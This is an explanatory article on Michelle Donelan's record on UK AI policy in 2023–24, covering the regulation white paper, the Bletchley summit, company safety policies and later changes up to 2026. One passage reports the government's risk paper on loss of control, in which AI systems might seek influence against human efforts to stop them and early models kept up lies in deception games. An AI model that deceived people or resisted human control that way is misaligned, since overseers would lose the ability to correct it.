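# Michelle Donelan and UK AI policy, 2023–24: the regulation white paper, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

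## Who is Michelle Donelan, and what did her office control?

Michelle Donelan (born 1984) is a British former Conservative politician. She was the first Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, the cabinet minister in charge of UK artificial intelligence (AI) policy, from February 2023 to July 2024, with a break of nearly twelve weeks for maternity leave. During her tenure the government published a white paper (a set of policy proposals, often ahead of legislation) on regulating AI, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and set up the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. Rishi Sunak, prime minister throughout, took a close interest in AI and made several of the best-known announcements himself.

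Donelan worked in marketing before she entered Parliament in 2015 as MP for Chippenham, in Wiltshire. *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan*, the government's official biography, gives the dates of her posts. She became universities minister in February 2020. Boris Johnson promoted her to Education Secretary on 5 July 2022, as his government was collapsing, and she resigned less than 36 hours later, the shortest cabinet tenure in British history. Liz Truss made her Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport that September. Sunak kept her there when he took over, then moved her to the new science department on 7 February 2023. AI was not new to her, because the culture department had been in charge of digital policy.

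### The new department

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from parts of two older departments. Physics World's *Science elevated to cabinet position in UK government shake-up* (2023) reported that he split the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy into three, and that its science and research work went to DSIT. The digital brief and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small policy unit, came from the culture department. DSIT also took in the Government Office for Science and became the sponsor of UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most public research money.

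Donelan told regulators in a letter sent on 17 March, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2023), that Britain now had a single department for scientific and technical innovation "for the first time ever". This somewhat overstates the department's novelty, since Harold Wilson's government had a Ministry of Technology in the 1960s and a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills existed from 2007 to 2009. DSIT did put AI policy, research funding and digital regulation under one minister. It also inherited three unfinished bills, on data protection, digital markets and online safety, which took up much of that minister's time.

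### What a Secretary of State could and could not do

Donelan could publish policy, set up teams inside her department, write to regulators and spend the money the Treasury had allotted to DSIT, but she could not put new legal duties on AI companies by herself. That takes an Act of Parliament, or regulations made under one, and the prime minister and cabinet choose the bills for each session. In December 2023, in answer to a question from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she said not to expect an AI bill that session.

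Donelan depended on Parliament to pass the bills she inherited. The Online Safety Act passed in October 2023 and the digital markets bill in May 2024. The data protection bill lapsed when Sunak called an early election.

Donelan's March letter went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and financial services coordinate their work. These regulators are independent of ministers, so she had to ask for their help. She hoped the forum would help other regulators share what they knew about AI, feed its research on coming technologies (she mentioned large language models) into a central assessment of risks, and help build a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms can try out new products. Nothing in the letter reads as an instruction, and she proposed that officials work out the details "subject to your agreement".

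She had even less authority over the companies building the most advanced models. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' new jobs, asked DSIT what she had controlled when it considered her job with Fullbrook Strategies, a public relations and lobbying firm. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), DSIT replied that she had "no statutory powers" over the release of frontier models, though she did decide the government's position and policy on them. The Bletchley summit used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Donelan therefore could not have legally stopped a company from releasing such a model, even if it had refused to let the government examine it first.

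She had more direct influence over funding, but even there her part often ended early. She launched a pilot fund to help small firms train their staff in AI. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) about another of her later jobs, at the training company Makers, ministers did not see the individual awards, and DSIT paid the grants only after she had left. She also chaired the AI Opportunity Forum, which Sunak had announced. The forum brought in companies such as Microsoft, Google and Vodafone to encourage businesses to adopt AI, and it met three times.

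### Timeline, and who did what

The table sets out the main steps in AI policy during her tenure and the people who took them.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2023 | Creation of DSIT | Sunak, who appointed Donelan to lead it |
| 6 March 2023 | Science and Technology Framework | Sunak and Donelan |
| 15 March 2023 | About £900 million for computing in the Budget | Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor |
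| 29 March 2023 | White paper on AI regulation | Donelan |
| 24 April 2023 | First £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Sunak and Donelan |
| 28 April 2023 | Start of Donelan's leave | Chloe Smith took over as Secretary of State |
| 7 June 2023 | First announcement of an AI safety summit | Sunak |
| 18 June 2023 | Ian Hogarth named chair of the taskforce | Sunak and Smith |
| 20 July 2023 | Donelan's return | Smith left the government |
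| 26 October 2023 | Announcement of the AI Safety Institute | Sunak |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Donelan opened it, Sunak closed it |
| 6 February 2024 | Response to the white paper consultation | Donelan |
| 1 April 2024 | Agreement with the US on testing AI models | Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary |
| 5 July 2024 | Donelan's departure from office | Voters, the day before |

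The gap between April and July 2023 matters to Donelan's record because Smith, a Conservative MP and former Work and Pensions Secretary, was then full Secretary of State. Under a 2021 law, a minister can take paid maternity leave and stay in the government as a "Minister on Leave" while someone else holds the post. *Ministerial Appointment* (2023), the official notice of Donelan's return, records that Smith left the government the same day.

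In those weeks, Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington, and Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in print about a race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce. Both decisions shaped later events, but Donelan made neither. She was also not responsible for the promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the UK early access to their models, which Sunak made public that June.

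Donelan can claim credit for the taskforce's launch, four days before her leave began. It was first named after foundation models, which are large models that developers train on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. ACOBA records her view that her main role in AI policy was setting up the AI Safety Institute, including the taskforce that became it. That is broadly fair, but the taskforce acquired its chair and much of its early direction while she was on leave.

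### Five critical technologies

The new department published its first major document, the Science and Technology Framework, on 6 March 2023. Its stated aim was to make the UK a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, and it divided the work into ten areas, including research funding, skills, regulation and access to infrastructure. It also identified five critical technologies. The Family Online Safety Institute's speaker profile, *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan MP*, lists them as quantum, AI, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecoms, with DSIT as the lead department for all five.

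In this scheme AI was one of several equal priorities, and the case for it was mainly economic. In her letter to regulators eleven days later, Donelan cited a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to 10.3%, or £232 billion, to UK GDP by 2030. The forecast was made well before the models that were then alarming people. The risks of advanced models became a much larger part of the government's case over the following months.

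### The computing programme

Training and studying large AI models takes more specialised computing power than British universities had. The March 2023 Budget set aside about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a set of machines designed for AI work and open to researchers. The government later decided to build the supercomputer in Edinburgh.

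On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Donelan raised funding for the AI Research Resource from £100 million to £300 million. The money paid for Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge that was quicker to build and went into service in early 2024, and Isambard-AI, a £225 million system in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Three weeks after her announcement, Hunt promised a further £500 million for AI computing over the next two years.

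In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of these plans: £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and the £500 million that Hunt had added. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without providing the money. The £300 million for Cambridge and Bristol was already committed and went ahead.

Labour then partly reversed its decision. In January 2025 it set a target of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June it promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, close to the amount it had withdrawn ten months before. Isambard-AI, the most substantial hardware to come out of Donelan's time in office, opened fully in July 2025 and was then the most powerful computer in the country. Researchers have it largely because the money was committed before the election.

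### After July 2024

Boundary changes had broken up Donelan's Chippenham seat, so she stood in the new constituency of Melksham and Devizes at the general election on 4 July 2024. She lost to Brian Mathew, a Liberal Democrat, and left office the next day. Labour's Peter Kyle succeeded her as Secretary of State, and Liz Kendall followed him in September 2025.

She has since worked as an adviser. ACOBA's *Donelan, Michelle* (2025) lists five roles, beginning with a directorship at Medivys in October 2024 and a post with Elastik in January 2025. The other three, in August and September 2025, related to her former brief, and ACOBA attached conditions to them. At Fullbrook Strategies she could advise on online safety and free speech abroad, but for two years after leaving office she could not advise on UK policy, including policy on frontier models. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025)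 records that her work for the consultancy PUBLIC excluded AI. Makers teaches AI skills, and she joined its advisory board on the understanding that she would have no contact with government.

The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Michelle Donelan* (2026) confirms that Donelan took up a paid consultancy at King's College London in May 2026, in place of a fellowship he had advised on in April. According to Magnus's *Advice Letter* (2026), her role is to advise the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence on strategy and policy development.

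Donelan appears to have made no published statement about AI since she left office, apart from the account of her own role that ACOBA reported. She came closest on 4 June 2026, when she joined a public discussion after a lecture by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. King's College London's *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI* and Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) both name her as a participant, but the Fulbright piece, which reports Tufekci's argument at length, quotes nothing from Donelan. It is therefore hard to know whether she still holds the views on regulation that she defended as a minister.

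Andy Burnham abolished her old department on 20 July 2026, at the start of his premiership and two years after she left it. *Machinery of Government changes*, the official fact sheet, gives as the reason that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, whose new title appears in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Online safety, telecoms and digital government went to the culture department. AI strategy and the AI Safety Institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, moved to the Cabinet Office. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan was the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

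The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought breaking up DSIT was a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop wrote that the department had struggled at first to gain influence in Whitehall, but had got through the upheaval of its creation and could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's own digital services. She doubted that a move to the centre of government would help, since the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. Her point about coordination is persuasive, but the largest steps on AI in 2023 came from Downing Street even while DSIT existed, and the new arrangement formally puts AI policy where much of the initiative already lay.

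The handover was slow. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee wrote to three secretaries of state because it was still unclear where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

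## How did she propose to regulate AI, and when would she have legislated?

Donelan planned to have Britain's existing regulators oversee AI, guided by a common set of principles, and to delay new legislation until the government understood the risks better. Her Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the plan on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Boris Johnson's government had outlined a similar approach in a policy paper in July 2022, before her department existed.

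### The March 2023 white paper

Five principles were to apply in every sector. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. Organisations that develop or use them should be open about when and how they use AI, and able to explain its decisions in as much detail as the risk requires. Systems should treat people fairly and respect their legal rights. Someone should be accountable at each stage of a system's life, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and seek redress.

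Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, judging each use of AI by its likely results. DSIT gave the example of a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop, which would not need rules as strict as those for a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Because DSIT was regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, it saw no need for a rigid legal definition. It described AI by two traits, adaptivity (finding patterns that its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (acting without a person's ongoing control), and left regulators to work out the details.

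The principles had no legal force at first. Regulators could apply them only through their existing powers, and DSIT acknowledged that this would create no new rights or routes to redress. DSIT expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows". This duty would oblige regulators to consider the principles seriously but leave decisions to their judgement. DSIT would drop the idea if regulators were applying the principles well without it. Donelan (2023) was slightly more cautious in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, a letter to Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee. She wrote that such a duty "may be required".

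A team inside government would do the work that no single regulator could. It would monitor whether the framework was working, assess AI risks across the economy, look out for new developments and help firms to test products. DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator, arguing that it would cause confusion and probably conflict with existing regulators.

"Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," Donelan wrote in the white paper's foreword. She argued that legislating too early could put undue burdens on businesses. She also expected the technology to change and wanted rules that could change with it. Her argument at this stage was mostly about growth and public confidence. She named physical harm and threats to national security among the risks, but did not mention people losing control of AI.

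### Money and homework for the regulators

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 409 written responses to its consultation. Most respondents supported the duty on regulators, and most thought that people harmed by AI had inadequate means of redress. DSIT published the government's reply on 6 February 2024 under the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, and admitted that some of those regulators were poorly prepared.

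DSIT offered regulators £10 million for research, tools and skills. It also asked 14 bodies, from the Bank of England to the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their AI strategies by 30 April 2024. Each strategy was to cover the AI risks in the body's field, whether it had the skills to handle them, what it was doing to apply the principles, and its plans for the next twelve months.

The strategies mostly described how existing law covered AI. The Financial Conduct Authority matched the principles to rules it already enforced and proposed no new rules for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office pointed out that the principles closely resembled those of data protection law. The medicines regulator went further and planned to move some AI medical software into higher risk classes, which face closer checks before sale. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal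 with much of the discrimination that AI might cause, warned that its small budget limited what it could do.

The £10 million would have come to about £700,000 each if split equally among the 14 bodies. On the day of the response, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked Donelan whether the agencies dealing with harms such as disinformation had received bigger budgets (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Donelan pointed to the £10 million and to support from her department. When Harding said this "sounded like no, they do not have more money", Donelan replied that many regulators had recent budget settlements and that the government could add more if it found gaps. The Commons science committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient that May.

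### The case for binding duties on a few developers

In February 2024, DSIT added an argument for binding requirements on the companies building "highly capable general-purpose AI", essentially what the Bletchley summit had called frontier AI. It conceded that its approach worked badly for these systems. Businesses in many sectors can build on the same model, so one flaw can cause harm in all of them, but no single regulator is responsible for the model itself. Regulators usually enforce the law against the organisation using an AI system, and that organisation may be unable to find or fix the fault.

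DSIT illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms. It rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job, and she brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates and that Quantum built it on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records.

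Equality law would probably hold the accountancy firm liable, as the last in the chain. Quantum might share the liability if it had acted as the firm's agent, had accepted equality duties by contract, or had negligently caused harm it should have foreseen. The Information Commissioner could also act against the accountancy firm for processing Ms Smith's data unfairly. Any of these routes would be hard to use against the foreign developer, although its model introduced the bias. The developer therefore has little legal reason to correct the bias, although it is best placed to do so, and small firms have a good reason to avoid AI tools altogether.

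The example is convincing about liability but only partly fits the proposed remedy. DSIT wanted to bind the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If Quantum had used an older or smaller model, the new rules would not have covered its developer, and Ms Smith would have been no better off.

DSIT suggested deciding which developers to cover by combining training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) with tests of what the model can do in areas where high capability could mean high risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Tests measure ability more directly but cannot be run until there is a model to test. DSIT thought the combination predicted capabilities "reasonably well" for the time being. It gave no figures, and proposed "dynamic" thresholds that the government could move as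 the technology advanced.

Developers above the threshold might have had to disclose information about their training data, manage risks and meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and unfair bias. DSIT also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing models before release, including those that developers planned to release openly. It did not settle who would enforce such requirements.

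Paragraph 76 of the response sets out when the government would consider legislating. Ministers would have to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not be confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
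- binding rules would cut risk significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These are sensible questions to ask before passing any law, but they make a demanding test because all five conditions must be met and ministers alone decide whether they are. DSIT set no deadline and no measure of failure. In theory, one important developer's refusal to cooperate would be enough to meet the condition on voluntary measures. But the government would need to know about the refusal, and much of its information about unreleased models came from the companies themselves.

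### How far did her position move?

In March 2023 the only new legal duty Donelan was considering was one for regulators. By the autumn she was talking about legislation on AI itself. She told the Commons on 9 November that "we will eventually have to legislate", but that the government first had to understand the risks, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). In December she ruled out a bill that session but told Clark's committee that every country would have to legislate in time. The transcript is in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

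On 6 February 2024 she defended the response before the Lords committee. She said the government was "not lurching towards legislation" partly because a law might be out of date before it took effect and would "bind our hands". In a written statement the same day, Donelan (2024) repeated that legislation would ultimately be necessary and warned that acting too soon could stifle innovation.

Donelan's position on what a law should cover had changed considerably. Her department had started with a possible duty on regulators and now argued for regulating developers, with a method for choosing which ones. Her position on when to legislate had hardly changed. DSIT promised further discussion papers and an update by the end of 2024, but no draft bill, and the election came first. The duty on regulators had, if anything, become less certain, because DSIT still expected to introduce it but now said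 it would "evaluate whether it is necessary". Sunak had also been cautious, saying in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

Her most practical argument was that legislation would be too slow. She told MPs that a bill took about a year to pass and that the next generation of models would arrive within six months. This was a good reason to seek voluntary testing at once, but a weaker reason not to start on a bill, because ministers could have done both and later models would also have needed rules.

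### The objections, and her replies

Clark asked Donelan the most awkward question, because the white paper had already promised what he wanted. His committee had called in August 2023 for a tightly focused AI bill, and he worried that the EU and the US would set the rules while Britain waited. At the December hearing he asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators had to follow the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on that one aspect of AI and leave out the rest. She gave no example of the harm such a clause would do. Her general case for waiting rested on uncertainty about frontier models, which had little bearing on whether Ofcom should have to consider fairness and transparency.

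Sarah Munby, the senior civil servant at DSIT, gave a better answer at the same hearing. She said most regulators already had the legal powers they needed but lacked guidance on using them. Clark asked for a formal, published study of the gaps in those powers. Donelan said that any single study would soon be out of date and the work had to be continuous, though a study that the government kept up to date would have met both concerns.

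The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the government's priorities in its report on large language models, published on 2 February 2024. Antoniou's *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024) summarised the complaint as a disproportionate emphasis on safety at the cost of missed opportunities. The committee wanted more attention to near-term harms. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), it also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

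Donelan told the peers that safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin", and that people would not use AI they feared. She refused to rank near-term risks above others because nobody knew when the others would arrive, and some might be months away. That was a fair point, and it has held up better than the peers' confidence that the larger dangers were remote. On regulatory capture, she said that her department spoke to firms of every size and that about a third of those at the Bletchley summit came from civil society. In a letter to the committee on 16 May 2024, she added that the government had hired its own technical experts. Wide consultation and in-house expertise both help, but the government still depended on the largest companies for access to their models.

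Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to bring in AI legislation through a private member's bill. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in the law, and required businesses that used AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. The Lords debated the bill on 22 March 2024 (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)), and Viscount Camrose, Donelan's junior minister for AI, opposed it for the government. Donelan had told MPs in December 2023 that a separate AI regulator would duplicate the work of others and take a long time to set up. The bill passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

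Trade unions wanted specific laws for the workplace. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, said AI was already affecting who got hired and fired, and accused ministers of "ducking this issue", according to Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws*. DSIT promised new guidance on recruitment and said existing employment law and tribunals provided a strong foundation, although its own story of Ms Smith weakens that claim.

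Businesses were happier with the response. The Confederation of British Industry applauded the decision not to rush, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind praised it in the UK government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Companies that expected to face binding rules had an obvious reason to welcome a delay. The press release also quoted Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, but he welcomed the admission that new legislation would be needed and urged the government to move quickly.

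Labour wanted that legislation straight away. In the November debate Matt Rodda, its AI spokesman, asked how ministers would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme, or stop an existing member from leaving. He noted that the King's Speech included a bill on London's pedicabs but none on frontier AI. Donelan replied that Britain already had regulators, that the Bletchley testing agreement was "monumental", and that a law would take too long. She did not say what would happen if a company refused. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, proposed a statutory code requiring developers to share their safety test results with the government.

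### Copyright and automated decisions

The Intellectual Property Office tried to broker a voluntary code between AI developers and copyright holders on the use of creative work in training, but the talks had failed by February 2024. Donelan told the Lords committee that she did not rule out legislation, and in May she accepted that copyright law might need clarifying. Computer Weekly reported that the committee called the government's position "inadequate and deteriorating". In December 2024 Labour proposed changing the law to let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and other artists objected strongly. In 2025 Parliament required ministers to report on the question and assess the economic effects, which left the dispute unsettled.

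The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have let organisations make more of their important decisions about people by computer alone. Those affected would have had the right to receive information, make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. After the bill lapsed, Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made much the same change, with tighter limits where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. A candidate like Ms Smith can ask for a person to review her rejection, but the review does not change the model behind it.

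### Frontier AI legislation under Labour

Labour ministers who had criticised Donelan for waiting to legislate later delayed their own bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills contained none on AI. That November Kyle, by then Secretary of State, said he would put the voluntary testing agreements into law within a year. By June 2025 he had postponed the bill to a later session and was considering a broader one that would also cover copyright.

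In 2023 Sunak's government said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI. Sunak, who became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, has argued since leaving office that regulating AI is wrong.

Andy Burnham gave a much darker account of the risks on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction, and called for international agreement on four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency next year.

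Burnham announced no bill to impose the guardrails on developers. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute. He did promise to pass a cyber security and resilience bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The first thing DSIT said ministers would have to decide before legislating was whether existing safeguards were adequate. If Burnham's description of the danger is right, it is hard to argue that they still are. But his requests depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, as Donelan's approach did in 2023.

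## What did the Bletchley summit agree, and what part did she play?

Donelan and Sunak sought voluntary cooperation from other governments and the AI companies at the AI Safety Summit. The summit brought about 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed a plan for testing new models, and all the countries present welcomed a scientific report on the subject.

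Sunak called the summit and led its second day, when national leaders met the heads of the AI companies. Donelan launched the formal preparations, asked the companies to publish their safety policies, ran the first day and answered to Parliament afterwards.

### Preparing for the summit

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for continuing international work, safety measures for individual companies, joint research, and examples of AI being used for good. Donelan opened the formal preparations that week. Sunak's two representatives, the senior official Jonathan Black and the technology investor Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and the companies.

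The organisers kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the main concerns as misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers planned to leave misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and, in Britain, to the white paper's programme. They planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. To hear from more people, they arranged four earlier events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK.

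### The October 2023 risk paper

On 26 October, Sunak gave a speech on AI and the UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the dangers, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The paper was not official policy. It concluded that the risks were serious and uncertain enough to need much more research. It divided them into harms to society, misuse and loss of control, and treated some as much more certain than others.

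They treated bias as an existing problem, since models can absorb and magnify the prejudices in their training data. They also thought frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep making it easier for less skilled people to do harm. They expected it to make cyber attacks faster and more effective, but could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They reported that experts disagreed about the risk from biological weapons, and that researchers had not yet tested whether a model helped more than an ordinary web search.

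The paper expressed the least certainty about loss of control, which it said could happen in two ways. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI was cheaper or better at making them, until taking those decisions back became too difficult. Or AI systems might act to increase their own influence. To do so, a system would need a disposition to reduce human control, which could come from a malicious instruction or a goal its developers never intended, and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. According to the paper, the models of 2023 lacked this ability but showed early signs of relevant skills, such as keeping up a lie in simple games of deception. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

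They also warned that AI might speed up AI research and leave less time to prepare. In 2023 this was one possibility among many, but by November 2026 Burnham was treating it as an immediate concern.

### The companies' safety policies

In September 2023 Donelan asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, issued on 27 October, lists six replies, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a seventh, from Inflection, a smaller American developer.

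Alongside the replies, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to nine kinds of safety process. It offered the guide as a "menu" and required nothing. Many leading companies had already promised six of the nine in July: testing models for dangers, sharing information, protecting models from theft, taking reports of flaws, labelling AI-made material and researching risks. The additions included monitoring for misuse and checks on training data.

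The remaining process was responsible capability scaling. A developer using it assesses the dangers of a new model before building it and again before releasing it. The developer sets limits in advance on the risk it will accept, and describes them in terms that outsiders could test. It might, for example, decide not to release a model that makes cyber attacks significantly easier. For each limit it chooses the safeguards it will need, and if a model reaches the limit before those are ready, the developer stops work or holds back the release. Once the safeguards are in place, it checks how much risk remains. Officials also suggested setting lower limits as warnings, because a model might pass a main limit before anyone noticed.

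Donelan compared this to a "smoke alarm". Companies would look for risks, and everyone would know at what level they would respond and how, she explained, according to Storyfa's *AI needs smoke alarm for safety, say ministers*, a repost of an article in The Times. The comparison makes the idea easy to grasp but also makes it sound a little better than it was. A smoke alarm goes off automatically, whereas each developer would set its own limits and decide whether to stop. Officials recommended outside checks and warnings to governments, but no company had to accept either.

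Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had compared the six companies' policies with the guide. Their paper, *AI Safety Policies*, gave each company up to two points for each of 42 recommended practices. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Microsoft referred to the one OpenAI was still writing. No company met the recommendation to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

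The review was quick, and the researchers were scoring what companies had written, so a high score did not prove that a company acted safely. But they could make the comparison only because Donelan had asked for the policies and her officials had supplied something to measure them against. Her request needed no new law and was one of her more useful contributions to the summit.

### Her views on frontier risk

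Donelan's tone changed a good deal during 2023. Her March foreword to the white paper was mostly about growth and public confidence. In a written statement on 19 September (UK Parliament, 2023), she noted "growing concern" about the safety of frontier models, and by the end of October she was talking openly about catastrophe.

Donelan gave three speeches in the week before the summit. At the think tank Onward on 24 October, she rejected the charge that putting safety first was overcautious and said it was important to "truly grip the problems before you stack on solutions" (LBC, *AI safety is priority for the UK, Tech Secretary says*, 2023). On 30 October she spoke at the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit, where she listed "catastrophic risks" among the possible dangers and said the greatest risk of all was to do nothing (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*).

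In her speech at Guildhall that evening, Donelan went further, declaring that "science fiction is now science reality" and that countless experts were warning "plain and simple" that humans might lose control. The government's own paper had been more careful, reporting that many experts thought this very unlikely. She also said frontier companies made up 0.1% of the AI sector, and argued that making them safer would help the other 99.9% by giving people more confidence in AI.

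Donelan was more measured when she opened the summit. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she introduced four themes for the morning's discussions: risks to global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the effects of building AI into society. She said some of these risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She did not say which risks were in which group, but going by the paper published the week before, bias and AI-assisted fraud would have been in the first and loss of control in the second.

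Donelan also feared that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". She said safety could not be left to chance, neglect "or to private actors alone". Her example of what governments could do together was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which she praised for changing how companies behaved. The comparison was awkward because the protocol set binding limits on the production of harmful chemicals, while she was asking AI companies for voluntary measures.

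### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

Donelan announced the Bletchley Declaration in her opening speech, so the negotiators had settled its text before the discussions began. Besides the UK, the signatories included the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the larger EU members. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies, accepting that these might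 differ, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

The Declaration's value was diplomatic, because governments that agreed on little else had accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories did not agree to limit any model, require tests, or define an unacceptable level of risk. The Declaration has no means of enforcement, and its only deadline is the next meeting. It also does not mention the concentration of power that Donelan had warned about.

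In her Commons statement on 9 November, Donelan described the declaration as going further than it did. Hansard records her saying that the countries had "agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities, when they had encouraged others, chiefly developers, to be open about their plans for doing so. She also said they had agreed on fairness, accountability, privacy and several other principles, but in the text they only recognise that these matters need "to be addressed".

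The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists further ideas that some participants wanted but left for later summits. One was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, at least above a certain level of capability. Others were to let governments test models early in training and to require an infallible off-switch for AI used in critical infrastructure. Several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

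### The invitation to China

Some Conservatives objected to China's presence. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, urged Sunak to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and could not be trusted to respect any agreement. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, still attended. He was among the first speakers Donelan introduced, according to City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*.

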